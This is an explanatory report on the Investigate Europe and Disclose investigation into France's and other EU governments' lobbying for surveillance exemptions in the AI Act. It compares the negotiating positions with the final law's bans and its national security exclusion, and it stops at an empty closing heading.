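# The Investigate Europe and Disclose reporting on France's push for surveillance exemptions in the EU AI Act

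## What did Investigate Europe and Disclose publish, and what law was it about?

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* is an investigative article by Maria Maggiore, Leïla Miñano and Harald Schumann. Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists from several European countries, published it on 22 January 2025. It covers the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, particularly the closed negotiations over what the Act would let police, border guards and security services do. Its central claim is that France led a group of governments in a largely successful effort to weaken the Act's limits on state surveillance.

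Investigate Europe named eight partner outlets: Disclose in France, Efsyn and Reporters United in Greece, EUobserver in Belgium, Il Fatto Quotidiano in Italy, InfoLibre in Spain, netzpolitik.org in Germany and Publico in Portugal. Disclose is a non-profit investigative newsroom, and netzpolitik.org covers digital rights. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre listed the article on the day it appeared, qualifying its description of the lobbying with "allegedly". Biometric Update, a biometrics trade publication, covered the story in *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* before the Act's first bans took effect.

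The evidence comes from more than 100 documents and from conversations with people who were in the negotiations. Maggiore and colleagues quote mostly from the minutes of Coreper, the committee in which the member states' ambassadors to the EU prepare the Council's decisions. They also quote a text that the French government sent to the Council on 24 November 2023, and a working document from the European Parliament's legal service. They do not say who wrote the minutes, which matters a little because an official record and one delegation's notes on the others are not equally good evidence of anyone's exact words.

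The article cites three unnamed people: a source in the Parliament who took part in the negotiations, a jurist from the EPP (the Parliament's centre-right group), and an official who attended the last round of talks. At least two belong to the Parliament, which had wanted tighter limits, so the claim about what governments asked for has to rest mainly on the documents.

Investigate Europe and Disclose had relied on an internal French document before. In December 2023, Disclose (2023) described France's objections to a draft media freedom law that restricted the use of spyware against journalists. That document was also addressed to the Council, and the dispute also concerned national security.

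### What the Act bans and what it treats as high-risk

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from uses the Act bans as unacceptable to uses it barely regulates, such as spam filters. The dispute over surveillance concerns the top two levels.

Article 5 of the text that became law in 2024 bans eight practices. Three have little to do with the police in particular: manipulating people, exploiting the vulnerable, and "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated matters. The other five bear more directly on surveillance:

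- scraping faces from the internet or from camera footage, without a specific target, to build a facial recognition database
- emotion recognition (inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data) in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation, where software sorts people by their bodily traits in order to infer such things as their race, religion, political opinions or trade union membership
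- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, in practice mostly facial recognition that compares passers-by with a database

The Act allows high-risk systems, subject to duties that a text in the register of the Council of the EU lists as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Social Europe's *The AI Act* describes high-risk systems as those that can harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law. Many state uses of AI fall into this category, including software that helps police weigh the reliability of evidence and tools that border authorities use to assess the risk a traveller poses.

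The two sides in the negotiations could therefore disagree over whether the Act should ban a given police tool and, if it did not, which duties should apply.

### Who negotiated the Act, and when

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of the 27 member states' governments, then amend and adopt them. Ministers cast the Council's formal votes, but ambassadors or their deputies do most of the bargaining beforehand in the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper, from its French name).

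Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks called a trilogue. TIME described this as the final stage, in which the Parliament and the member states look for a version of the law that both can accept. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all the governments and goes back to Coreper to find out how much it can concede.

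The public can watch the Parliament's committees debate a law, but Coreper meets in private. A government can take a position there that its voters and national parliament never hear about, so the minutes were still news more than a year after the meetings.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 18 November 2022 | Coreper meets; these are the earliest minutes that the article quotes |
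| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| October and November 2023 | Coreper holds the other meetings that the article quotes |
| 6 to 8 December 2023 | The final trilogue ends in a provisional deal |
| 2 February 2024 | Coreper approves the deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 22 January 2025 | Investigate Europe publishes |
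| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |

Most of the quotations come from the 2022 meeting and from autumn 2023. The 2022 meeting took place less than three weeks before the Council adopted its position, so France was trying to shape the governments' own text. By autumn 2023, the Parliament had a rival text with wider bans, and the ambassadors were discussing what to concede.

The last trilogue began with 21 open issues, according to Social Europe. When the negotiators broke off on 7 December after 22 hours, they had agreed in principle on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*, reported that the banned law enforcement practices were still holding up the deal. The anonymous official in the Investigate Europe article remembers the exhausted negotiators first reaching the prohibitions at six in the morning in that session.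 The negotiators closed the deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

TIME had already reported during the trilogue that the French, German and Italian governments wanted to weaken parts of the Act. That dispute centred on foundation models, and France is home to Mistral AI, one of the companies that would have to follow the rules for them. Maggiore and colleagues added internal documents about surveillance that identified governments by name.

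### Why the story came out eleven days before 2 February 2025

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages, as Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. Its first two chapters were the first to apply, on 2 February 2025. They contain the bans and the provisions that exempt some state uses of AI from them. Publishing in January meant the public could learn about these gaps before the bans applied.

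Maggiore and colleagues write in their first sentence that "in a matter of days" governments will have the power to use AI for several kinds of surveillance. This gets the Act's effect backwards. Before 2 February 2025 the AI Act banned nothing, and whatever limits existed came from other law, such as data protection rules and national constitutions. The bans that took effect that day could only reduce governments' powers or leave them unchanged. The documents are relevant to a somewhat different complaint, that the Act restricted those powers less than it would have without French pressure.

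The rules also came into force before the Commission's AI Office had issued its guidelines on how to apply them, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on unacceptable AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved*.

The high-risk duties start later still. The Act originally set their starting dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June. As of December 2026, most of these strict duties do not apply yet, although they are the usual reassurance when a police tool escapes a ban but counts as high-risk.

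### Exclusions and exceptions

Maggiore and colleagues use "loopholes", "exemptions" and "exceptions" more or less interchangeably for two different legal devices, both of which France wanted.

An exclusion takes a use of AI outside the Act altogether. For example, Article 2(3), the national security exclusion, would cover a domestic intelligence agency that runs live facial recognition at a railway station to find a foreign spy, if it does so exclusively for national security. The Act's ban on live facial recognition would not apply, nor would any duty to register the system or get approval. The agency would still have to obey its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but the authorities that enforce the AI Act would have no power over the system.

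An exception permits a use that the Act would otherwise ban, but the Act still applies to that use. Suppose the ordinary police run the same software at the same station to find an abducted child. The Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for a short list of purposes, which includes searching for abduction victims. The country must first have passed a law that allows such searches. The police also normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they start, and they break the Act if they skip that step.

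Some uses escape a ban more simply, because it doesn't cover them. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools, so it doesn't cover emotion recognition software used by a border guard. The Act still classifies that software as high-risk and attaches duties to it, so this is much closer to an exception than to an exclusion.

The exclusion is far more useful than the exceptions to a government that wants few limits on how it uses the software. Its scope depends on what "national security" covers, and the state that wants to use the software is also the first to decide whether that use qualifies. If ordinary policing of demonstrations counts as national security, the conditions on the exceptions lose much of their purpose.

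### The English, French and German editions

This report uses the full English text but only a headline and a summary of the German edition. For the Disclose article, it relies on passages that Ugo Bernalicis, a member of the French National Assembly for the left-wing party La France insoumise, quoted in parliament. Its comparison of the editions is therefore uneven.

The headlines differ in whom they blame. The English one puts France at the head of a "member state campaign". *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question by Bernalicis from May 2025, includes the web address of Disclose's article, which suggests a headline meaning roughly "Artificial intelligence: France opens the way to mass surveillance in Europe", with no mention of other governments. netzpolitik.org's headline, "Wie die Ausnahmen in der KI-Verordnung landeten" ("How the exceptions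 ended up in the AI regulation"), is about process, though its summary also names France as the main negotiator of loopholes.

The French edition seems to have gone further on one point. A week after publication, Bernalicis's question to the government, *Directive européne sur l’intelligence artificielle*, cited a Disclose source who said that France was the only country to ask for a total exclusion covering every aspect of maintaining public order. The English edition doesn't include this statement, but reports that eight other governments supported the French position at a later meeting. Both can be true, since the eight may have backed France's demand or a milder form of it. Still, French readers come away thinking that France acted alone, while English readers come away thinking that it led a bloc. The mention of public order is also important because it ties the exclusion to everyday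 policing as well as to intelligence work and counterterrorism.

The English article shows a photograph of some of the documents, but its text reproduces none in full. It quotes a sentence or two from some and only describes others. The English article and Disclose both quote, in closely matching words, the French ambassador's demand of 18 November 2022 that the exclusion stay "at all costs" ("à tout prix").

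In its text of 24 November 2023, the French government asked that police remain able to search for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge. The English edition quotes a limiting condition, that the person "is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk". Bernalicis left out that condition when he quoted the letter to the Assembly, and it is unclear whether Disclose's article included it. His quotation includes the phrase "critères objectifs" ("objective criteria") where the English edition has an ellipsis. Together, the two quotations describe a narrower request than the one the Assembly heard.

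netzpolitik.org also had earlier material of its own. Soon after the final trilogue, Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, described a document from those talks that set out what the governments hoped to push through, including emotion recognition and the automated classification of people by race. That report came more than a year before Investigate Europe's and drew on a trilogue document instead of Coreper minutes, so it offers a check on the later story.

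## What do the documents say France and other governments asked for?

Maggiore and colleagues attribute at least one position to 19 of the EU's 27 governments. They name France most often, but on several issues they name only other governments.

| Date | Governments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2022 | France | Keep security and defence outside the Act |
| A later meeting, no date given | Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland, Bulgaria | Support for France's position |
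| October 2023 | Spain | Predictive policing is an important police tool |
| 15 November 2023 | France | Permit wider use of the technologies, or companies may leave |
| 24 November 2023 | France | Let police search for people by signs of religion or politics |
| November 2023 | Ireland, Czech Republic, Finland | No complete ban on predictive policing |
| 29 November 2023 | Denmark, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia | Keep new bans narrow, particularly for the police |
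| Late November 2023 | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary | Allow live facial recognition for more crimes |
| Late November 2023 | Greece | Exclude prisons and border zones from any ban |

Some quotations from the minutes are clearly a note-taker's summary. The French warning about companies is in reported speech, and "generally critical" summarizes what several ambassadors said. The minutes are therefore better evidence of each government's position than of its ambassador's exact words.

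### The national security demand of November 2022

According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, the French ambassador insisted that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs". In October, PYMNTS, a payments news site, had reported on a new draft from the Czech presidency in which an exemption for military, defence and national security covered any use of AI systems. France was therefore asking to keep an exemption already in the governments' draft, and the quotation doesn't show who added it.

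Maggiore and colleagues interpret France's demand as an exemption for all authorities whenever national security required it. The ambassador's reported words were "security and defence", and "security" could mean intelligence work or much ordinary policing.

The official record doesn't settle what France and other governments asked for. On the AI Act, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) has only a sentence stating that the committee "prepared this item for the Council meeting" and a German statement supporting the text. It contains no French statement, so the leaked minutes must be a different and fuller record. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* offers some outside support for the reporting, attributing the exemptions for military, defence and national security systems to "the will of a number of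 Member States". Ministers then adopted the text unanimously on 6 December 2022.

The article does not date or quote from the later meeting at which eight governments backed France. Together, the nine governments represented about 43% of the EU's population. That was enough to block a law in the Council, which takes at least four governments representing over 35%. No source reports that they threatened to do so, but a presidency looking for a deal would have had to take them seriously.

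Bernalicis quoted an anonymous Disclose source as saying that France alone sought a total exclusion. If the source meant national security in general, this would be wrong, because all 27 governments had accepted that exclusion in December 2022. The claim makes more sense if it means that only France wanted things like the policing of demonstrations to count as national security. However, only the anonymous source supports that claim, and none of the quoted minutes mention public order.

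### The policing demands of autumn 2023

France made its national security demand seven months before the first trilogue, while the governments were still writing their own position. The demands about biometrics and predictive policing came during the trilogues, which began on 14 June 2023. By then the governments were trying to stop the Parliament from adding bans. The Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places without exception, as well as emotion recognition by police and border guards, most biometric categorisation, and software that predicts offending. Its position also had no national security exclusion, according to a text from the Council of the EU.

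Spain held the Council presidency, so it had to find a compromise. In October 2023, its ambassador told Coreper that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". The presidency had used almost the same words in a note to the ambassadors dated 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), calling it "an important tool for an effective work of the law enforcement authorities". The ambassador was probably presenting that paper, so the opinion may not have been purely Spanish. But Spain did have an interest of its own, since Maggiore and colleagues report that only Spain and the Netherlands admit to using such software.

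At least one quotation from the minutes closely matches an official document from the same month, which also helps to authenticate the leak.

The October note set out possible compromises on most of the disputed bans:

- **Live facial recognition:** police could use it to investigate 16 serious crimes, where the Commission had originally proposed 32.
- **Emotion recognition:** the Act could either ban specific uses in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, or ban them only in workplaces and schools.
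- **Biometric categorisation:** a ban could cover political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, unless the trait had a direct link with a specific crime or threat.
- **Predictive policing:** a ban could apply where the authorities restricted someone's rights solely on the software's prediction, without human supervision.

On 15 November, the French delegation warned that if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies, companies might "relocate their business to regions where fundamental rights did not play a role". Maggiore and colleagues connect this warning with France's wish to protect firms such as Mistral AI. The warning is weaker evidence of a surveillance agenda than the other French statements, because the argument is commercial and the quoted words do not mention the police or any particular surveillance tool.

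### The French text of 24 November 2023

Bernalicis identified the sender of the French text as the secrétariat général pour les affaires européennes, the government office that coordinates France's positions on EU matters. The presidency had consulted governments between 9 and 23 November, partly through written questionnaires, so the text may have been a late reply.

Together, the two published quotations show France asking that police remain able to search for people by "objective criteria" that express their religion or politics, but only in cases of violent extremism or terrorist risk. Bernalicis left out that limit, so the request as he quoted it seems to cover any believer or activist. He also said that police would search this way using real-time algorithmic video surveillance, but the words he quoted from the letter don't mention real time.

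The phrase "objective criteria", which appears next to "religious belief", probably narrows the request. The ban on biometric categorisation mainly targets software that guesses what people believe from their face or build. Software that looks for a badge only has to detect an object. France may have wanted to make sure that the ban didn't also cover searches by clothing or symbols.

The request was broad even with the limit. The limit describes the person the police are looking for, but to find that person in a crowd, the software has to check everyone in view, including everyone else wearing the same badge. "Involved in violent extremism" is also a looser standard than being suspected of a particular crime, and the quoted passage doesn't specify who would decide whether someone met that standard.

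### The ambassadors' meeting of 29 November 2023

On the same day as the French text, the presidency sent the ambassadors a second note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), to prepare them for a meeting on 29 November. It has the same title as the October note. Referring to the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States", the presidency proposed to accept only a few of the Parliament's bans, in narrow form, and to treat most of the other practices as high-risk. The note is official confirmation that resistance to the bans went well beyond France.

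At the meeting, Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban to be proportionate and limited to cases with "a risk of discrimination". Portugal, Slovakia and the Netherlands made similar arguments, and the minutes describe them all as "generally critical" of extending prohibitions to law enforcement. Maggiore and colleagues cite these statements in their account of emotion recognition, where they say that lobbying by "France and member states" helped keep the technology available to police and border authorities. They quote no French statement on emotion recognition. The timing also fits their account poorly, because the presidency had already dropped the option of a ban in policing and border control by 24 November. If governments' objections led it to do so, they were probably made in the earlier consultations.

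In late November, France and six other governments asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. According to the article, several states wanted "dozens more" added. Restoring the Commission's original list would have added 16, so either some governments wanted a longer list than the Commission's, or "dozens" is an exaggeration.

Greece "demanded an explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban. Maggiore and colleagues interpret this as a request for live biometric analysis of citizens, refugees and asylum seekers. The word "exclusion" suggests that Greece wanted the bans not to apply in those places at all, rather than to allow the use under conditions.

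The presidency also asked governments to compromise on national security. It agreed that it was "imperative to spell out this exception", but the Parliament seemed unwilling to accept the 2022 wording. The presidency therefore proposed keeping the full exclusion for military and defence uses and writing a separate, softer clause for national security. Eight governments may have spoken in support of France's position at this meeting, but the article does not confirm this. The ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*.

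### The Council's proposal in the final trilogue

The best independent check on the minutes is the text that the Council presented in the final trilogue, which Henning published in full soon afterwards. It sets out what the governments jointly asked of the Parliament, in their own words. Several clauses are labelled "draft agreement", "Commission compromise" or similar, so the text isn't purely a list of the Council's wishes, but the clauses on scope, biometric categorisation, predictive policing and emotion recognition have no such label.

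The Act would not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes". On national security, it would only be "without prejudice to the competences of the Member States", whatever type of body a state entrusted with the task. This would have preserved governments' existing powers without expressly excluding every national security system from the Act. It was less than France had demanded "at all costs", and less than the full exclusion that governments eventually got in the final Act.

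**Biometric categorisation.** The Council would ban sorting people by race, religion or philosophy, politics, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would not apply where such a trait had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". A drafting note gives religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. The exception is close to what France asked for on 24 November, but the presidency had suggested almost the same one five weeks earlier. The Council's condition was somewhat stricter than France's because it required a specific crime or threat. Its list of protected traits was also longer than the one in October.

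The proposed ban on predictive policing covered placing a person under criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction, without reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts "and without a meaningful human assessment". All of these conditions had to hold for the ban to apply, so a police force could avoid it by having an officer properly review the prediction. The clause also didn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, made a similar complaint in *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, which described an early Council compromise, possibly a different draft, as too vague to prohibit any of the discriminatory systems then in use.

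The Council would ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classify it as high-risk elsewhere. Police and border guards could keep using it, as Denmark and the others had wanted.

The proposal's crime list had grown from 16 entries in October to 19. It dropped racism and xenophobia and added computer crime, environmental crime, trafficking in cultural goods and the seizure of aircraft or ships. This fits the report that seven governments pressed for a longer list, though 19 is far fewer than the original 32. The governments also made concessions, dropping threats to critical infrastructure as a ground for live facial recognition and accepting that a judge must authorise each use, although in an emergency the police could start first and request authorisation within 48 hours. The clause on live facial recognition has no exclusion for prisons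 or border zones, so Greece had not got what it wanted at this stage.

### The final night, and how much France influenced the deal

Maggiore and colleagues write that Spain wanted to finish the last trilogue before the European elections, in which far-right parties were likely to gain, and before Hungary took over the presidency in the second half of 2024. The anonymous official who was there presented the result as a success: "we achieved that every product would be authorised by an independent national authority". This can't be literally right, because in the Council's proposal judges would authorise each use of live facial recognition, and nothing comparable applied to every product.

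The Parliament's side was divided. Citing the news site Euractiv, Henning writes that Dragoș Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, supported the Council's demands for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in the Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed them, and the Parliament's team eventually responded with its own list of further bans. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that on 8 December the Parliament and the Council were still examining proposals on police use of remote biometric identification in separate rooms. Disagreement within the Parliament, rather than French pressure, could explain some of its concessions.

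The documents are good evidence that France took the positions attributed to it, and its foreign minister later told parliament that France had sought exemptions for national security. The documents are much weaker evidence that France caused the outcome. The national security exclusion was in the draft before the French ambassador defended it, and the exception for biometric categorisation was in the presidency's note before the French text arrived. France could have influenced those drafts earlier, in working-level meetings or informal contacts, but showing this would require records of who asked for each change and who objected. The Parliament source who said of the surveillance exemption that "we lost it" was describing a defeat by the governments, not identifying which of them mattered most.

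The bargaining continued after the deal. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reported an objection from Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the Parliament. Hahn said that a draft of 22 December let police use facial recognition on recorded footage without court approval, and that the negotiators had not agreed to this. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reported that certain countries "led by France" were still trying to change parts of the text shortly before the ambassadors voted on 2 February 2024. The latest minutes that Maggiore and colleagues quote are from November 2023, before these events.

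## How much of what they asked for became law?

The final Act is weaker than the Parliament's position on all five disputed surveillance issues. It is stricter than the Commission's original proposal on four and weaker on the fifth, national security. The Council column below shows the governments' joint proposal in the final trilogue.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
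|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Excludes only military AI | Excludes only military AI | Excludes military and defence AI; leaves states' national security powers untouched | Excludes military, defence and national security AI |
| Live remote biometric identification in public | Police ban with three exceptions; 32 crimes | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Police ban with three exceptions; 19 crimes | Police ban with three exceptions; 16 crimes |
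| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban on sorting by sensitive traits, except with consent | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link with a crime or threat | Ban on inferring sensitive traits; some sorting of biometric data allowed |
| Emotion recognition | No ban; high-risk in policing and border control | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Ban in workplaces and schools only | Ban in workplaces and schools only |
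| Predictive policing | No ban; high-risk | Ban on predicting offences from profiling or past behaviour | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality |

Maggiore and colleagues write that governments campaigned to "dilute" the law, which is right if the comparison is with the Parliament's text. But three of these bans were not in the Commission's proposal. The Parliament added them in 2023, and the governments then accepted narrower versions.

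On national security, the charge holds whichever starting point is used. The governments got more than they had jointly proposed in the last trilogue. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, dates the full exclusion to the final stages of the negotiations. The published minutes don't show who persuaded the Parliament to give way.

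The final ban on predictive policing is wider than the one the Council proposed, since it covers making the prediction as well as acting on it. Maggiore and colleagues write that the Act allows these systems "as long as there is human oversight", but the Act allows software only to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. An officer who merely signs off on a score from someone's profile doesn't seem to meet that condition. The ban still has large gaps. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude predictions about locations, companies and administrative offences from it.

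### The 16 crimes

Annex II of the Act lists the crimes for which police may search for a suspect with live facial recognition. It has 16 entries, as Maggiore and colleagues report. The Council's list of 19, which Henning published, also included computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

The governments that wanted a longer list ended up with 16 entries, the same number as in the presidency's October 2023 compromise. The final list drops arson as well as racism and xenophobia, and adds environmental crime and the seizure of aircraft or ships. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, where the Commission had proposed three.

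The list of crimes limits only one of the three exceptions. The other two let police use live identification to find missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.

The negotiators also changed the safeguards after the Council made its proposal. In an emergency, police must request authorisation within 24 hours instead of 48, and they can no longer postpone the impact assessment. But an independent administrative authority can now give the authorisation in place of a judge.

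Governments got more of what they wanted in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret its articles. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the Council's negotiating position treated prisons and border control areas as non-public, so the ban on live identification would not apply there. Recital 19 of the final Act does the same, which gives Greece much of what its ambassador had asked for. The Council also wanted officers to be able to identify people who could not or would not prove who they were during an identity check. Recital 33 preserves that ability without requiring prior authorisation.

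Some of the bans may not bind Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from parts of EU law on policing. According to the European Commission, Ireland may decline the rules on live identification. Denmark may also decline the bans on biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction as they apply to police.

### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This could suggest that an intelligence agency loses the exclusion for a system once the police use it too. Recital 24 makes the answer depend on each use instead:

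- If the police borrow an intelligence agency's system, even temporarily, the Act applies to their use of it.
- If a company sells a system for both policing and national security, it must make the system comply with the Act. A security agency can still use that system for national security without the Act applying to that use.
- If an agency takes a system sold for police work and uses it for national security, that use falls outside the Act.

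The word "exclusively" is therefore a weaker limit than it looks. The same cameras and software can move in and out of the Act's scope depending on why someone is using them. Vogiatzoglou expects few companies to find it profitable to build systems for national security alone. That would limit how many products escape the Act entirely, but it wouldn't stop an agency from buying an ordinary police product and using it under the exclusion.

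The definition of national security limits the exclusion more. The Commission's guidelines adopt the definition used by the EU's Court of Justice, which covers threats grave enough to destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social order, such as terrorism. Under the guidelines, the Act always covers ordinary police work, including the prevention of threats to public security. The exclusion depends on purpose, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from it, but a police force investigating crime cannot. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can settle what the Act means.

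### Facial recognition at a climate protest

If police film a climate march and run live facial recognition on the crowd, the Act's requirements depend on whether their purpose is national security or ordinary law enforcement.

| | National security | Ordinary law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | No | Yes |
| National law | The Act requires none | The country must have passed a law that permits this use |
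| Authorisation | The Act requires none | A judge or independent authority must approve first; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours |
| Registration | The Act requires none | Police must register the system in an EU database, but may do so afterwards in an emergency |
| Impact assessment | The Act requires none | Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before use |
| Notification | The Act requires none | Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use |

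Ordinarily, police could not scan the march just to see who was there. They would need a specific target and one of the three permitted purposes. The list of crimes does not include blocking a road. It does include "environmental crime", but that refers to harming the environment, for example through illegal trade in endangered species. Sabotage is also on the list, so police could ask to look for someone suspected of damaging a pipeline, if the offence carries a long enough sentence.

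The public would not see the registration, because police systems go into a closed section of the database. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes a document that credits the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, with changes to the Council's position, including exemptions for police from the mandatory publication of AI systems.

Maggiore and colleagues write that police could "freely" target such a march if they have "national security concerns". This overstates what the law permits, because concerns alone would not be enough under the Court's definition. The Court distinguishes threats to national security from "tensions or disturbances, even of a serious nature", which affect public security, and most protests could at worst be the latter. But the article is right about the risk of abuse. A police force that wrongly called its operation national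 security would not need approval under the Act, so nobody enforcing the Act would check that label in advance.

Police could also film the march and run facial recognition on the recording the next day, which the ban does not cover. Article 26(10) will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime. It will require authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, for targeted searches for a suspect, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect. These rules don't apply until December 2027, so for now data protection law and national law set the limits. This gap seems bigger in practice than the national security exclusion, since police don't need to claim anything unusual to use it.

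### Are police "free" to categorise people?

Maggiore and colleagues write that police will be "free" to use biometric systems that determine people's race, politics or religion. The claim probably comes from the end of Article 5(1)(g), under which the ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Out of context, the last phrase looks like a blanket exemption for the police.

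The European Commission interprets it much more narrowly, as permission to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, including for law enforcement. Recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Under this reading, police may filter photographs for people with red hair, but they may not use software to guess from faces which people are Muslim. The drafting is unclear enough that a government could argue for the broader meaning.

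Even then, "free" would be the wrong word, because a gap in the ban does not authorise anything and the EU's data protection rules for police allow them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The clause also does not permit police to collect images of "any individual" or buy data from companies, although the article says they may. Another part of Article 5 bans the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases.

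The final Act does not contain the exception for traits linked to a crime, which resembled France's request of November 2023. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so software that searches a crowd for a political badge seems to fall outside it anyway. Police who then identified the wearer by face in real time would have to follow the rules on live identification.

The claim that the Act gives governments new powers has a similar flaw. Article 5(5) lets a country set stricter rules on live identification or allow none of the exceptions. Maggiore and colleagues also write that high-risk technologies will need safeguards "like a court authorisation". Most will not need authorisation, because the Act requires it only for certain uses of remote biometric identification. They are right that companies can decide for themselves that a product is not high-risk, but not if the product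 profiles people.

### The dispute over the Court of Justice's rulings

Vogiatzoglou told Maggiore and colleagues that the national security exclusion conflicts with Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022. Both rulings concern data retention laws, which force telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications.

The 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*, was about French and Belgian laws. The Court rejected governments' argument that EU privacy law did not apply because the treaties leave national security to the member states. It reasoned that companies were storing the data, and EU law governs companies. Only measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing duties on companies, fall outside EU privacy law. The Court held that states may order blanket retention for national security only when they face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable.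 The order must also be limited in time and open to independent review.

Maggiore and colleagues do not name the 2022 ruling. It is probably *VD and SR*, a French case about insider dealing, in which the Court rejected a general duty to keep communications records for a year to fight market abuse. In an Irish case the same year, the Court also refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. In the rulings the article mentions, the Court was judging the national laws that made telecoms companies keep the data, although the article says it found that French companies had breached EU law.

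Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers companies that do national security work for a state. Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog that this ignores the distinction the Court made in 2020, and that the case law overrides the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) conclude more modestly from the same ruling that the treaties did not require the EU to exempt national security.

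The Court's rulings are more convincing as an argument for interpreting "national security" narrowly and continuing to apply data protection law. The Court was deciding whether an existing privacy law applied to certain companies. It did not hold that every new EU law has to cover national security, and lawmakers can normally choose what a law leaves out. Vogiatzoglou also points out that EU data protection law still applies if an intelligence agency's AI system uses personal data that a company or police force collected.

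This partly supports Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer who told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions will have little practical impact. Ekker argues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because constitutions and other national laws still protect fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security either. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Dutch intelligence service, which must follow national rules on data quality and trustworthy algorithms that resemble parts of the AI Act, but they doubt that every member state has equally good rules.

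Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that in most cases oversight "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". The people affected are often vulnerable, and may be unable to complain or may not trust the authorities to take them seriously. Both could be right, Ekker about what is legal and van Brakel about what happens in practice. In the protest example, the Act's ordinary rules require someone to approve the scan before it starts. Under the exclusion, a marcher would probably have to discover the scan and then go to court. Data protection law requires some assessments in advance, but these are a weaker check than a judge who can refuse permission.

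### The law in December 2026

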